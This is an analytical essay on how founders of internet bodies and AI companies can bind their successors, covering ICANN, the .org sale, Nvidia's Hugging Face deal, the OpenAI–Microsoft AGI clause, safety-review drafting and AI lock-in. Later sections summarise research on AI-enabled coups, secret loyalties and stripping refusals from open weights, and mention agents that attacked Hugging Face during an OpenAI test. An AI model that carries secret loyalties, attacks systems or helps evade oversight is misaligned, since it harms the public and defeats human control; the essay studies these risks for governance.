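Forking doesn't work for everything that people can copy. Anyone can download the internet's directory of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, but the directory is useful because everybody relies on the same one. If someone published a rival version, the same address could lead to different websites depending on which directory a computer consulted. The bodies that look after internet names have therefore needed formal powers and vetoes.

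The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the set of functions for keeping this directory and coordinating the internet's numerical addresses. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit, took charge of these functions in 1998 and later performed them under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department could refuse to renew the contract and hire someone else, which gave ICANN a reason to act responsibly.

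In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role if internet users, companies and engineers could agree on a replacement that was not led by governments. ICANN submitted the agreed plan two years later. Four American states sued in the final days to stop the handover, but a judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

Five groups within ICANN now share powers that partly replace the department's. They represent national domain managers, other domain interests, address registries, governments and individual users. Together they can reject ICANN's budget and dismiss its directors. To dismiss the whole board, four groups must agree and no more than one may object. The board also needs their approval to change ICANN's most important bylaws. Separately, the regional address registries and the engineers who set internet standards can move their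 part of the work to another operator.

The rules survived the department's departure as overseer because it had made its exit conditional on a replacement. The groups have apparently never dismissed the board, so nobody knows whether they could act together against a determined board.

**The .org registry.** The Internet Society, a nonprofit, controlled the organisation that runs .org, which more than ten million websites used. In November 2019 it agreed to sell that organisation to Ethos Capital, a private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The money would have given the Internet Society a large endowment in place of income from a single business. Charities feared higher prices and censorship, but they could not easily leave because giving up a .org address would mean losing the links, email addresses and public recognition they had built up over years.

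Ethos offered to limit price rises for eight years and to create a "stewardship council" with a veto over some policies. The deal still needed ICANN's consent because ICANN's contract with the registry covered changes of control. California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and on 30 April 2020 it did, objecting that the registry would take on $360 million of debt and have to serve investors instead of the public.

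The .org registry stayed under nonprofit ownership because ICANN, an outside body, vetoed its sale after the registry's own parent had decided to sell. But ICANN was not an especially reliable safeguard. It refused the sale only after months of protest, and ten months before that refusal it had removed the cap on .org prices despite thousands of objections.

### What a fork of an AI model leaves behind

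If a company publishes a model's weights under an open licence, users can keep them even if the company's leaders change. They can run the model on their own computers and adapt it with further training, which costs far less than making the original. The comparison with open-source software no longer holds when they need a new model.

| What a successor needs | Terraform's users in 2023 | Users of a published AI model |
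|---|---|---|
| The current version | The full source code | The weights |
| A record of how it was made | The code's complete history | Often missing, since companies rarely publish their training data |
| Means of adapting it | Engineers | Engineers and modest computing power |
| Means of building the next generation | Engineers | Engineers, data and enormous computing power |

If each of OpenTofu's 18 engineers costs $300,000 a year, five years of their work costs $27 million. If a leading AI model costs $1 billion to train and becomes outdated in a year, keeping up for five years costs $5 billion, about 185 times as much. These figures are illustrative, but they show why several medium-sized companies could rescue Terraform and probably could not rescue a leading AI model.

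Outsiders have already built a replacement for a model that OpenAI withheld, but they needed a government's computer to do it. OpenAI published the full weights of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019 but did not release those of GPT-3, which followed in 2020. A volunteer group called EleutherAI set out to build an open equivalent with donated computing power. By February 2022 its largest model had 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. That July, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face released BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, which it had trained on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3 and did worse on many tests.

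Copyleft would not have forced OpenAI to publish GPT-3. A licence on one model cannot oblige its owner to release the next, and a company that only sells access through its own servers distributes no weights. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, a copyleft licence on a model might bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract.

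The threat of a fork also protects the wrong people for some purposes, because it makes leaders attentive to users who can leave. Suppose a company trains its published model to refuse questions about biological weapons. Users who resent this can copy the model and train the refusals away, though the people the safeguard protected never had a say. Benvenisti's trusteeship was meant for people who cannot leave, and a right to copy the weights does not help them.

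### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the platform's yearly revenue, so Nvidia presumably wants more from it than that revenue.

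Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Delangue had approached him about the sale. Huang promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", support models from every developer, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

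His announcement named nobody who could enforce this. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the promises, reports that Nvidia repeated most of them in a filing with the American securities regulator but left out the one about its own chips. Even the promises in the filing mainly inform investors, and a developer who relied on them would probably have no right to sue.

Ten weeks later, on 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would stand in while it looked for a successor. The board's new chair expected "customer commitments" to continue but did not mention Hugging Face. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, thinks the company has shown that it can operate without its founder but has not shown who will set its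 direction.

The purchase had not closed when Huang left. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported that it was due to close in the first half of 2027, and that Delangue had promised to keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever". Nvidia's next chief executive may therefore take over the platform without having made any of the promises about it.

Developers who leave Hugging Face can keep the models they have downloaded, within the terms of each licence, and can fork its main software libraries. But the platform itself is more like .org than Terraform, because a developer who moves her model to another site loses the audience that looks for models on Hugging Face and gains little unless many others do the same.

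Nvidia could also favour its own chips without breaking its word that nobody has to use them. For example, its chips could become the default and run every model faster, while rivals' chips remained available but harder to find in the menus. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products.

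Nvidia also bought SchedMD, in December 2025, but users of SchedMD's main program, Slurm, are in a better position. Slurm helps run supercomputers and is licensed under the GPL, so if Nvidia neglected it, the laboratories that depend on it could maintain a fork. Many of them have the engineers to do so.

The US Department of Justice is the nearest thing Hugging Face has to ICANN's veto. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October, says the department wants to know if owning the platform would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels for distributing AI. Such inquiries are routine and often lead to nothing. To block the purchase, the department would have to persuade a court on grounds of competition, which overlaps with openness but isn't the same thing. It could instead settle for conditions, such as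 requiring Hugging Face to treat rival chips equally for ten years. Unlike Huang's blog post, a court order containing those conditions would bind his successor.

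## How can principles be written to survive new technology?

Anyone who writes a principle for successors has to word it for technology that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders can check whether a company has followed precise wording, but new technology makes such wording obsolete. Suppose a court ordered Nvidia to treat rival chips equally on Hugging Face for ten years. By the eighth year, models might run on hardware that nobody now would call a chip, and somebody would have to decide whether the order covered it. Broad wording stays relevant for longer, but the people in charge can choose what it means.

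### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise (a speed limit), from standards, which are broad (a duty to drive carefully). In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained that they differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge works out afterwards what a standard required. Rules therefore take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so a rule is worth writing mainly when similar situations come up often.

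By that reasoning, an AI company should prefer standards, because it releases few major models and each differs from the last. But Kaplow was writing about courts and officials. In a company, the first people to apply a standard are usually the directors it is meant to restrain, as with OpenAI's promise to open-source its technology "when applicable". This is a strong reason to use rules even where they fit badly.

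Rules about technology go out of date fastest. Suppose a company promises an outside review of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the company could build an equally dangerous model with 1/32 as many calculations, without triggering a review.

Rules about people, votes and dates last much longer. In 2060, for example, someone could apply Anthropic's rule for ending the founders' special voting share without knowing anything about AI. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the transition begins once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, and lasts 450 days.

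### Three layers

Drafters can combine the two by putting them in separate layers, each with its own procedure for change. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which is a standard, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member governments can object. A company could do something similar:

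| Layer | Example | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people from catastrophic harm by the company's models | Directors, a large majority of shareholders and an independent trust, after a long delay |
| Procedures | Who reviews a model, what they may see and whether they can refuse | Directors and the trust, after public notice |
| Technical rules | Which models need review and which tests they must pass | The reviewers, within weeks |

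The technical rules in the bottom layer are the weak point. If managers can set the threshold for review so high that no model reaches it, they can abolish review in practice without changing the entrenched text above. Founders can guard against this by letting the reviewers tighten a technical rule at once but requiring the trust's consent to loosen one. They can also make each threshold expire after a year, so that every new model needs a review until the reviewers set a new threshold. This gives the company a reason to keep the rule up to date.

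People also need to know which layer a promise belongs to. Anthropic's promise to pause was in a policy that its board could revise, but many outsiders had treated it as a founding principle.

### What national constitutions suggest

The largest study of how long founding documents last is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the lawyer Tom Ginsburg. They listed more than 900 constitutions independent states had adopted since 1789, recorded when each began and ended, and coded the contents of as many texts as they could. They then estimated how features of the text and the country changed the risk that a constitution would end in a given year.

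Half of the constitutions lasted no more than about 19 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 3.6 per cent in the simple survival model used earlier. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

Wars, coups and other shocks explained some of the failures, but design also mattered. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were:

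- flexible, meaning fairly easy to amend, so that people could adapt them without starting again;
- inclusive, meaning that more groups had taken part in making them, for instance through a public vote, and so had a reason to defend them;
- detailed, perhaps because groups that bargain over details settle more of their disputes in advance and have more to lose if the deal collapses.

The finding on detail is surprising, because people often credit the long life of the United States Constitution to its brevity. But India's constitution is among the longest in the world and has been in force since 1950. Legislators have amended it more than a hundred times.

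The study can't show that these features make constitutions last longer. A country whose rival groups can negotiate a long constitution may already be more stable than its neighbours. The result on flexibility also depends partly on how the researchers classified changes. They treated a change as an amendment if the people making it claimed to follow the existing constitution's procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. A government can therefore transform a flexible constitution that still counts as surviving, while a government that wants the same change under a rigid one may have to replace it. Like the research on Danish companies, the study measures survival, not whether a founding purpose was kept.

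We can probably infer little about companies from the 19-year figure. Unlike a company, a state can't be bought in a merger and doesn't need investors' approval every year or two. No higher court enforces a constitution against a whole state, so it survives only while enough powerful people prefer to keep it. A company's founders can rely on courts, at least for duties that somebody has the right to enforce. Founders also tend to agree with one another when they write their principles, whereas constitution-makers are often rivals seeking protection from each other.

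As technology changes, the explanations in a set of principles stay applicable longer than the numbers. People outside the founders' circle who help write a company's principles, and gain some power under them, may defend them later. A company will also be more tempted to evade a rule it has no lawful way to update. Much of the detail in a long constitution concerns who holds which office and who must consent to what, so the example of long constitutions supports writing detailed procedures, but not filling the top layer of principles with technical thresholds.

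### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft learned how hard it is to attach a duty to a disputed technical term. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. VentureBeat reported that by 2023 OpenAI's website said its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI could thus sell rights to its ordinary products while reserving the most powerful technology for the nonprofit and its mission.

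Much depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI usually defined it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but the 2019 announcement described one that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. A model that did brilliant research in twenty sciences and could not run a shop might meet the 2019 description but not the usual definition.

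The two companies also had opposite interests, because OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from every year's delay. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information about a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a very profitable advertising system might meet this definition without being generally intelligent, and a system that could design a plague would not meet it unless someone could make money from the system.

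The number didn't end the argument either. In 2025 Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. That October the companies changed who would decide whether AGI had been achieved, and six months later they removed the need for a decision.

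| | Original form | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's rights to models | Pre-AGI models only | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Tied to pre-AGI technology | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

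The panel was a sensible response to bias, because its members would presumably have had less money at stake than either company, but it did not solve the problem of vagueness. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that outsiders did not know how the panel would work or which definition it would apply.

The panel's decision would also have had much less effect by then, because the companies gave up the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI from Microsoft when they improved its procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that its licence would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A finding of AGI would still have ended the revenue payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but it would no longer have excluded AGI itself from Microsoft's licence.

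In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they had agreed new terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the change was prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The new announcement from OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It makes the payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Decoder both take to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

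The new version is a better commercial contract because anyone can tell when 2032 arrives, whereas Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted. But the clause was there because of how powerful or dangerous the technology might become, and dates don't measure that. As with any contract, the two companies could also drop the clause once it became inconvenient for both, regardless of what it had meant for the public.

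A better trigger would describe the ability that worried the founders, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help. The drafters would have to decide in advance on a list of such abilities, any one of which would activate the trigger, and on people with no stake in the answer to judge the evidence. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have said they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point, when OpenAI will already know which definition suits it.

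### Redrafting a safety rule

Take a rule that many people would be happy to see in a company's founding documents:

> No model is released without independent safety review.

A new chief executive inherits the rule and dislikes it. She hires a consultancy that depends on the company for most of its income, gives it two days, receives a worrying report and releases the model anyway. She has complied, because the rule demands a review but not a favourable one. It also leaves open who chooses the reviewer. The founders could have written:

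> The company may release a model only after the Review Board approves the release in writing. The trust appoints the Review Board, whose members must have no financial interest in the company and may see any evidence they ask for.

The company then merges with a larger one. The merger agreement can replace the certificate of incorporation that contained the rule, and if the buyer purchases only the models, the rule stays behind with the old company. Calling the rule "binding on all successors" would not help much, since a certificate can't bind a buyer who never agreed to it. The founders need to make agreement a condition of the deal:

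> The company may not merge, or sell or license a model's weights, unless the other party has first accepted these rules in a contract that the trust can enforce.

This also stops the company from quietly licensing a copy of its weights to a buyer with no mission. But millions of people who download a model can't each sign a contract with the trust, so founders who want to publish weights would have to add an exception for models the Review Board has cleared for publication.

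Next, the company builds a model that only its own staff use. It writes most of the company's code and helps design its successor, but nobody reviews it because the company never releases it. Such a model can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, which a rule about releases would not have covered. Microsoft's 2025 agreement already mentions "models intended for internal deployment or research only".

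Replacing "release" with "use" would go too far, because reviewers have to run a model to examine it. It could also swamp them. If the company trained 40 versions a year and each review took two weeks, one team would need 80 weeks to finish a year's work. The rule therefore has to separate testing from use, and leave the list of models that need review to the technical layer:

> The company may not let a covered model act outside a sealed test environment, for customers or for its own staff, until the Review Board has approved that use in writing. The technical rules define covered models and sealed environments.

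The chief executive now moves development to a joint venture in which the company holds 49 per cent. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General anticipates part of this problem. It gives the safety committee oversight of the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates" as well as the nonprofit, and a related clause covers "any successor committee", so that OpenAI can't escape a duty by renaming the committee. But a 49 per cent stake might not count as control. It would be safer to look at what the venture needs from the company:

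> The company may not give staff, computing power, weights or unpublished methods to any organisation that develops covered models unless that organisation has accepted these rules.

Finally, criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, and the company believes that its latest, unreviewed model could find and repair the weaknesses within hours. A full review takes a month. If the rule has no exception, a conscientious executive may break it, and her successor will remember that she did. If it simply exempts emergencies, the chief executive will decide what an emergency is, and a rival's launch can easily feel like one. The founders could let other people decide and limit what they can allow:

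> In an emergency, the chair of the Review Board and one trustee may together approve a limited use before the full review. They must name the users and the purpose. Their approval ends after 14 days, and nobody may renew it without a full review. The trust must publish the reasons within 30 days.

The time limit works only if the company can switch the model off, so the exception should never extend to publishing or handing over the model's weights. The trust would also have to keep deputies on call, because the company would have no permission if nobody answered. People will still disagree about what counts as an emergency or a sealed environment, but the chief executive will no longer settle those disagreements.

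### Changing the rules, and the people who guard them

A redrafted rule offers little protection if the chief executive can quickly get it amended. Only directors can propose an amendment to a Delaware certificate, so a trust that finds a loophole must persuade them to propose a fix. Founders could give the trust a contractual right to have the board vote on its proposals within 60 days, and to publish any that the directors reject.

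Changes that weaken a rule should require the consent of both the trust and the directors. A delay also helps, because a board that is running out of money may agree to something it would refuse a year later. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A company could similarly require two votes a year apart, with at least one new trustee voting in the second. This process would be far too slow for updating a technical threshold, which is one reason to keep thresholds out of the entrenched text.

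Before a change takes effect, the company should publish the old and new wording side by side, how each person voted, and the evidence for the change. It should also publish an estimate of what the old rule would have cost it, to help outsiders judge whether the rule was harmful or just expensive. Anthropic gave no such estimate when it dropped its promise to pause. The company may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can show those to the trustees.

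All this depends on the trustees and on whoever chooses them. Suppose there are five, each serving a single five-year term, with one term ending every year. Barring early departures, anyone wanting to install a friendly majority would need three years of appointments. A trustee who can't be reappointed also has less reason to please her colleagues than one who needs them to reappoint her every year, as Anthropic's trustees do. But the trust may have to keep a poor trustee for longer, so the deed should let a court, or the other four trustees acting together, remove one for serious failings and publish the reasons.

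If the trustees choose all their own successors, they may drift from the founding principles together. Outside bodies, such as a national academy of sciences, could fill three of the five seats. These bodies should take no money from the company, and the deed should name a substitute in case one of them closes or declines the role. The deed should also set a deadline for filling vacancies, so that nobody gains by leaving a seat open. For example, a court could fill any seat that stays empty for 90 days.

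Even the number of seats on a board needs protection. Albert Barnes let Lincoln University, a historically Black university in Pennsylvania, nominate four of his foundation's five trustees. When a court allowed the foundation to enlarge its board to fifteen, the university could nominate only five trustees and lost its majority.

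## How firmly should successors be bound?

Founders who draft their rules carefully can bind people who are not yet alive, some of whom will have good reasons to disagree with them. Statesmen were arguing about whether this is fair long before computers existed. AI could raise the stakes because it might preserve a founder's principles for far longer than courts can, or let a later leader ignore them without anyone's help.

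### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where revolutionaries were deciding which of the old regime's debts and privileges to keep. Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, held that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without owning it outright. Jefferson concluded that a generation can bind only itself, and he worked out for how long:

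1. An obligation should lapse once most of the adults who were alive when it began have died.
2. He took a French table of deaths and imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year. It would always contain 348,417 people over the age of 21.
3. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

Thomas Jefferson argued that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He applied the same reasoning to endowments that earlier generations had given to churches, hospitals and colleges "in perpetuity". People live longer now, so his method would give a longer term. If everyone lived to exactly 81, for example, the term would be 30 years.

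Jefferson anticipated the reply that people who dislike an old law can repeal it. He thought a power of repeal was much weaker than an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can block a repeal that most people want. In the later *Jefferson Letter to Kercheval*, he made a milder proposal, that a constitution should provide for its own revision at stated periods, again of about nineteen years.

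In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, from February 1790, Madison replied that the idea was a great one but would not work as a general rule. If constitutions expired, a country might have no government while factions fought over the next one. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire too, and property would lose value as the date approached. He also thought the living owe the dead something for what they inherit. If one generation borrows to repel an invasion, its grandchildren benefit and can fairly help repay the loan, provided the burdens they inherit don't exceed the benefits. Finally, he argued that people tacitly consent to old laws when they don't object to them. Without that assumption, a society would need everyone's express agreement each time a child came of age.

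Madison's arguments suit a company better than a country. A new chief executive can read the company's certificate of incorporation before she takes the job, whereas nobody chooses where to be born. She also inherits the models, staff and money that the founders assembled, so it seems fair to hold her to their conditions. Jefferson's method would hardly let a company have founding principles, because if 15 per cent of the staff leave each year, most of the original staff will have gone within five years.

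But neither argument applies to people outside the company. They didn't accept its principles by taking a job, and may never have received anything from the founders. If an old rule endangers them, they can fairly demand a change, even if the company's leaders are content with it.

### Mill and the trial period

John Stuart Mill took a middle position in 1869, when Parliament was considering how to reform England's old endowed schools. He thought donors should be free to try unusual schemes after their deaths, because a government would probably allow only ordinary ones, but that the state should be able to change how the money was used after a fixed period. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* interpreted this period as fifty to a hundred years and called it far too long. It argued that thirty or forty years would be enough for a good scheme to prove itself, and too long for a silly one.

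A trial period makes sense when people can observe the results. Thirty years is long enough to find out whether a school teaches well. A rule against releasing dangerous models is harder to judge, because thirty years without a catastrophe could mean that the rule worked or that the company never needed it.

### The rule against perpetuities

English judges had already reached a compromise over private property in the rule against perpetuities, which they developed from the seventeenth century onwards. The rule voids a future interest in property unless it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created.

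Suppose a woman leaves shares in trust for her daughter, and then for any of her daughter's children who reach 21. The gift is valid because each child will have either turned 21 or died by 21 years after the daughter's death. If she instead leaves the shares to her first descendant to win a Nobel prize, the gift is void under the traditional rule, because that might happen in 300 years. An owner can therefore control property for the lifetimes of people she might know, plus roughly the childhood of the next generation. If the youngest of those people is a newborn who lives to 85, the owner's control can last 106 years.

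Courts also limited attempts to stop heirs from selling. *The Clinch of the Dead Hand*, an old law review article, describes how courts invalidated the will of a man named Hacker, who had directed that his property "must remain the Hacker estate forever".

More than half of the American states have since relaxed the rule enough for some trusts to last for several centuries or forever. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Florida now allows a trust to last 1,000 years, while many other states have only added an alternative limit of 90 years. Tax, rather than views about what the living owe the dead, drove much of this change. In 1986 Congress reformed a tax on gifts that skip a generation but exempted a certain amount, which made very long trusts attractive to rich families, and states competed for their business. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about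 $100 billion had moved to states without the rule by 2003.

Partly as a result, the dead now have a great deal of economic power. The philosopher Lam points out that we give the dead no political power, yet legal institutions and trillions of dollars in the United States are committed to carrying out their wishes.

The rule would not have restrained OpenAI or Anthropic much in any case. Corporations and charities can last indefinitely, and since 1995 Delaware has allowed trusts to hold shares without any time limit. So neither company's structure has to undergo the sort of review Mill wanted.

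### Could AI preserve a founder's values for ever?

Courts and trustees can keep a purpose alive only while people are willing to enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove this limit. The authors assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They are concerned with lock-in, a state in which particular values or rulers can no longer be displaced for a very long time. Their argument has four steps:

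1. An institution could store its values in an AI system that has discussed them with the founders in detail, and keep copies all over the world.
2. AI systems that share those values could replace the officials, soldiers and engineers whose own wishes now cause institutions to drift.
3. Whenever a difficult case arose, the institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original system and ask for its judgement. Other copies could supervise the systems that had been working for a long time and might have changed.
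4. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could detect and defeat anyone who tried to overthrow it.

Such an institution might last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper argues only that this is feasible, and doesn't try to show that it is likely.

The first step addresses a problem that drafters of ordinary principles cannot solve. A century from now, nobody will be able to ask OpenAI's founders what they meant by "when applicable", but people could ask an AI system that had learned the founders' views.

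Accurate storage is also the easiest part. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted. If an institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. But this works only if the errors are independent, as with the vetoes discussed earlier. If training gave every copy the same misunderstanding of the founders' purpose, the majority would be wrong however many copies the institution kept.

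Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned about the world. They admit it can be hard to tell whether a system has drifted or has responded sensibly to new facts. An institution that was very afraid of drift could forbid its systems to consider troubling arguments, or even halt technological progress so that no new situation arose. Either measure would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their values.

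The argument also depends on people learning to give AI systems the intended goals, which they can't yet do reliably. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can't be imprisoned and don't feel fear or attachment, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms. This objection is good against a ruler who relies on threats, but weaker against one whose engineers have learned to train obedience directly, since a system that reliably follows orders doesn't need to be afraid. The attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's engineers could not reliably train obedience in 2026.

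The fourth step is the furthest from anything a company could do. It concerns an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up. A trust with one special share in a Delaware corporation does not resemble such an institution. The paper also cites an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, such as coups, so lock-in would require AI that protected rulers from those as well.

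If it did, Jefferson's and Madison's arguments would both need rethinking. Jefferson derived his 19-year limit from the rate at which people die and are replaced, but AI systems that enforce a constitution need not die. Madison could infer consent from silence because people were able to object, but silence is weak evidence of consent if a government can detect and suppress objections.

### Leaders who no longer need anyone's help

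AI could also free a later leader from every principle the founders left. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse to carry out their orders. The paper describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this restraint. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, secretly train systems that serve them but appear to serve everyone, or keep the most powerful abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for themselves.

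Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 employees, each of whom independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling the press. The chance that all 100 will comply is 13 per cent (0.98<sup>100</sup>). If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and that model has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all respond the same way, so the leader has a 98 per cent chance of success. Real employees influence one another, so the gap would be smaller, but a leader can test the model beforehand and retrain it if it refuses.

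*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that governments can't treat the public too badly while their soldiers and police come from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer supporters, and then keep the same values in force. Such a leader, having broken free of the founders' principles, could lock in his own.

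The power of staff to refuse doesn't always protect a company's purpose. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used it against the directors who were supposed to guard the mission. If AI had been doing most of the employees' work, the directors might have dismissed Altman without losing the company. But if the AI systems had taken orders from Altman, he might have been able to ignore the directors. The result would have depended on whom the systems obeyed, which a certificate of incorporation doesn't normally settle.

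Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train models to refuse requests to help with coups or insert secret loyalties into other models. They also want independent experts to audit models for such loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the most powerful abilities. They acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power.

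### Do a model's principles bind its makers?

Anthropic and OpenAI already write principles for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution's absolute prohibitions include helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic wrote that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

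OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. The Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then those from ordinary users. This ranking mostly limits customers, but OpenAI has also included promises about its own conduct, such as never allowing its models to be used for mass surveillance.

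Each company can amend its own document, and neither is publicly known to need outside consent, so legally these principles bind a later chief executive no more than Google's list of forbidden applications did.

They might still restrain him in practice. If he told Claude to help him take control of the company illegally, and the training had worked, Claude would refuse. He would have to train a different model, which takes time and would normally involve engineers who could object. If AI systems had replaced those engineers, whether they helped him would depend on their training.

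However, he may not need to retrain anything. Davidson and colleagues note that some employees of AI companies can already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream models but not every specialised one.

A company could make its models resist any change to their principles, but then nobody could correct a mistake in those principles. Anthropic's constitution avoids this by letting Claude refuse to take part in something wrong while asking it not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that training has produced the intended values, but it also allows whoever controls the training to remove the refusals.

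To bind later leaders, founders would have to protect the training process as well as the founding document. For example, they could require an independent trust's consent to any change in whom the models obey, and give outside auditors access to the training records of every model the company uses, including those it never sells. The trust could then stop a leader from secretly training an obedient model, and the models would refuse to help him bypass the trust.

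### Binding the purpose, the procedure or the date

| | Bind the purpose tightly | Bind only the procedure for change | Let arrangements expire unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nobody may ever alter the mission | Any change needs the directors, a trust and a year's delay | The mission lapses after 20 years without a new vote |
| If the founders were wrong | Successors must obey a bad rule or evade it | Successors can correct it slowly | It ends by itself |
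| If a later leader is selfish | He has to reinterpret the purpose | He has to win over or replace the people who must consent | He only has to prevent renewal |
| If AI enforces the arrangement | Mistakes could become permanent | Change stays possible if people control the procedure | Change stays possible if the expiry date itself is safe |

Binding successors to a narrow purpose suits founders who expect those successors to be less principled than they are. But it also assumes that the founders understood a technology that didn't exist when they wrote the purpose. A broad purpose reduces the risk that they misunderstood it, but mostly by leaving successors to interpret the purpose themselves.

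If founders bind their successors only to a procedure for changing the principles, they can be wrong about AI and still leave something useful. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar for whole societies, with institutions that could be changed only by a few approved means, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But a procedure can't protect a purpose if everyone whose consent it requires wants to abandon that purpose. It also leaves the public unprotected if those people all come from inside the company.

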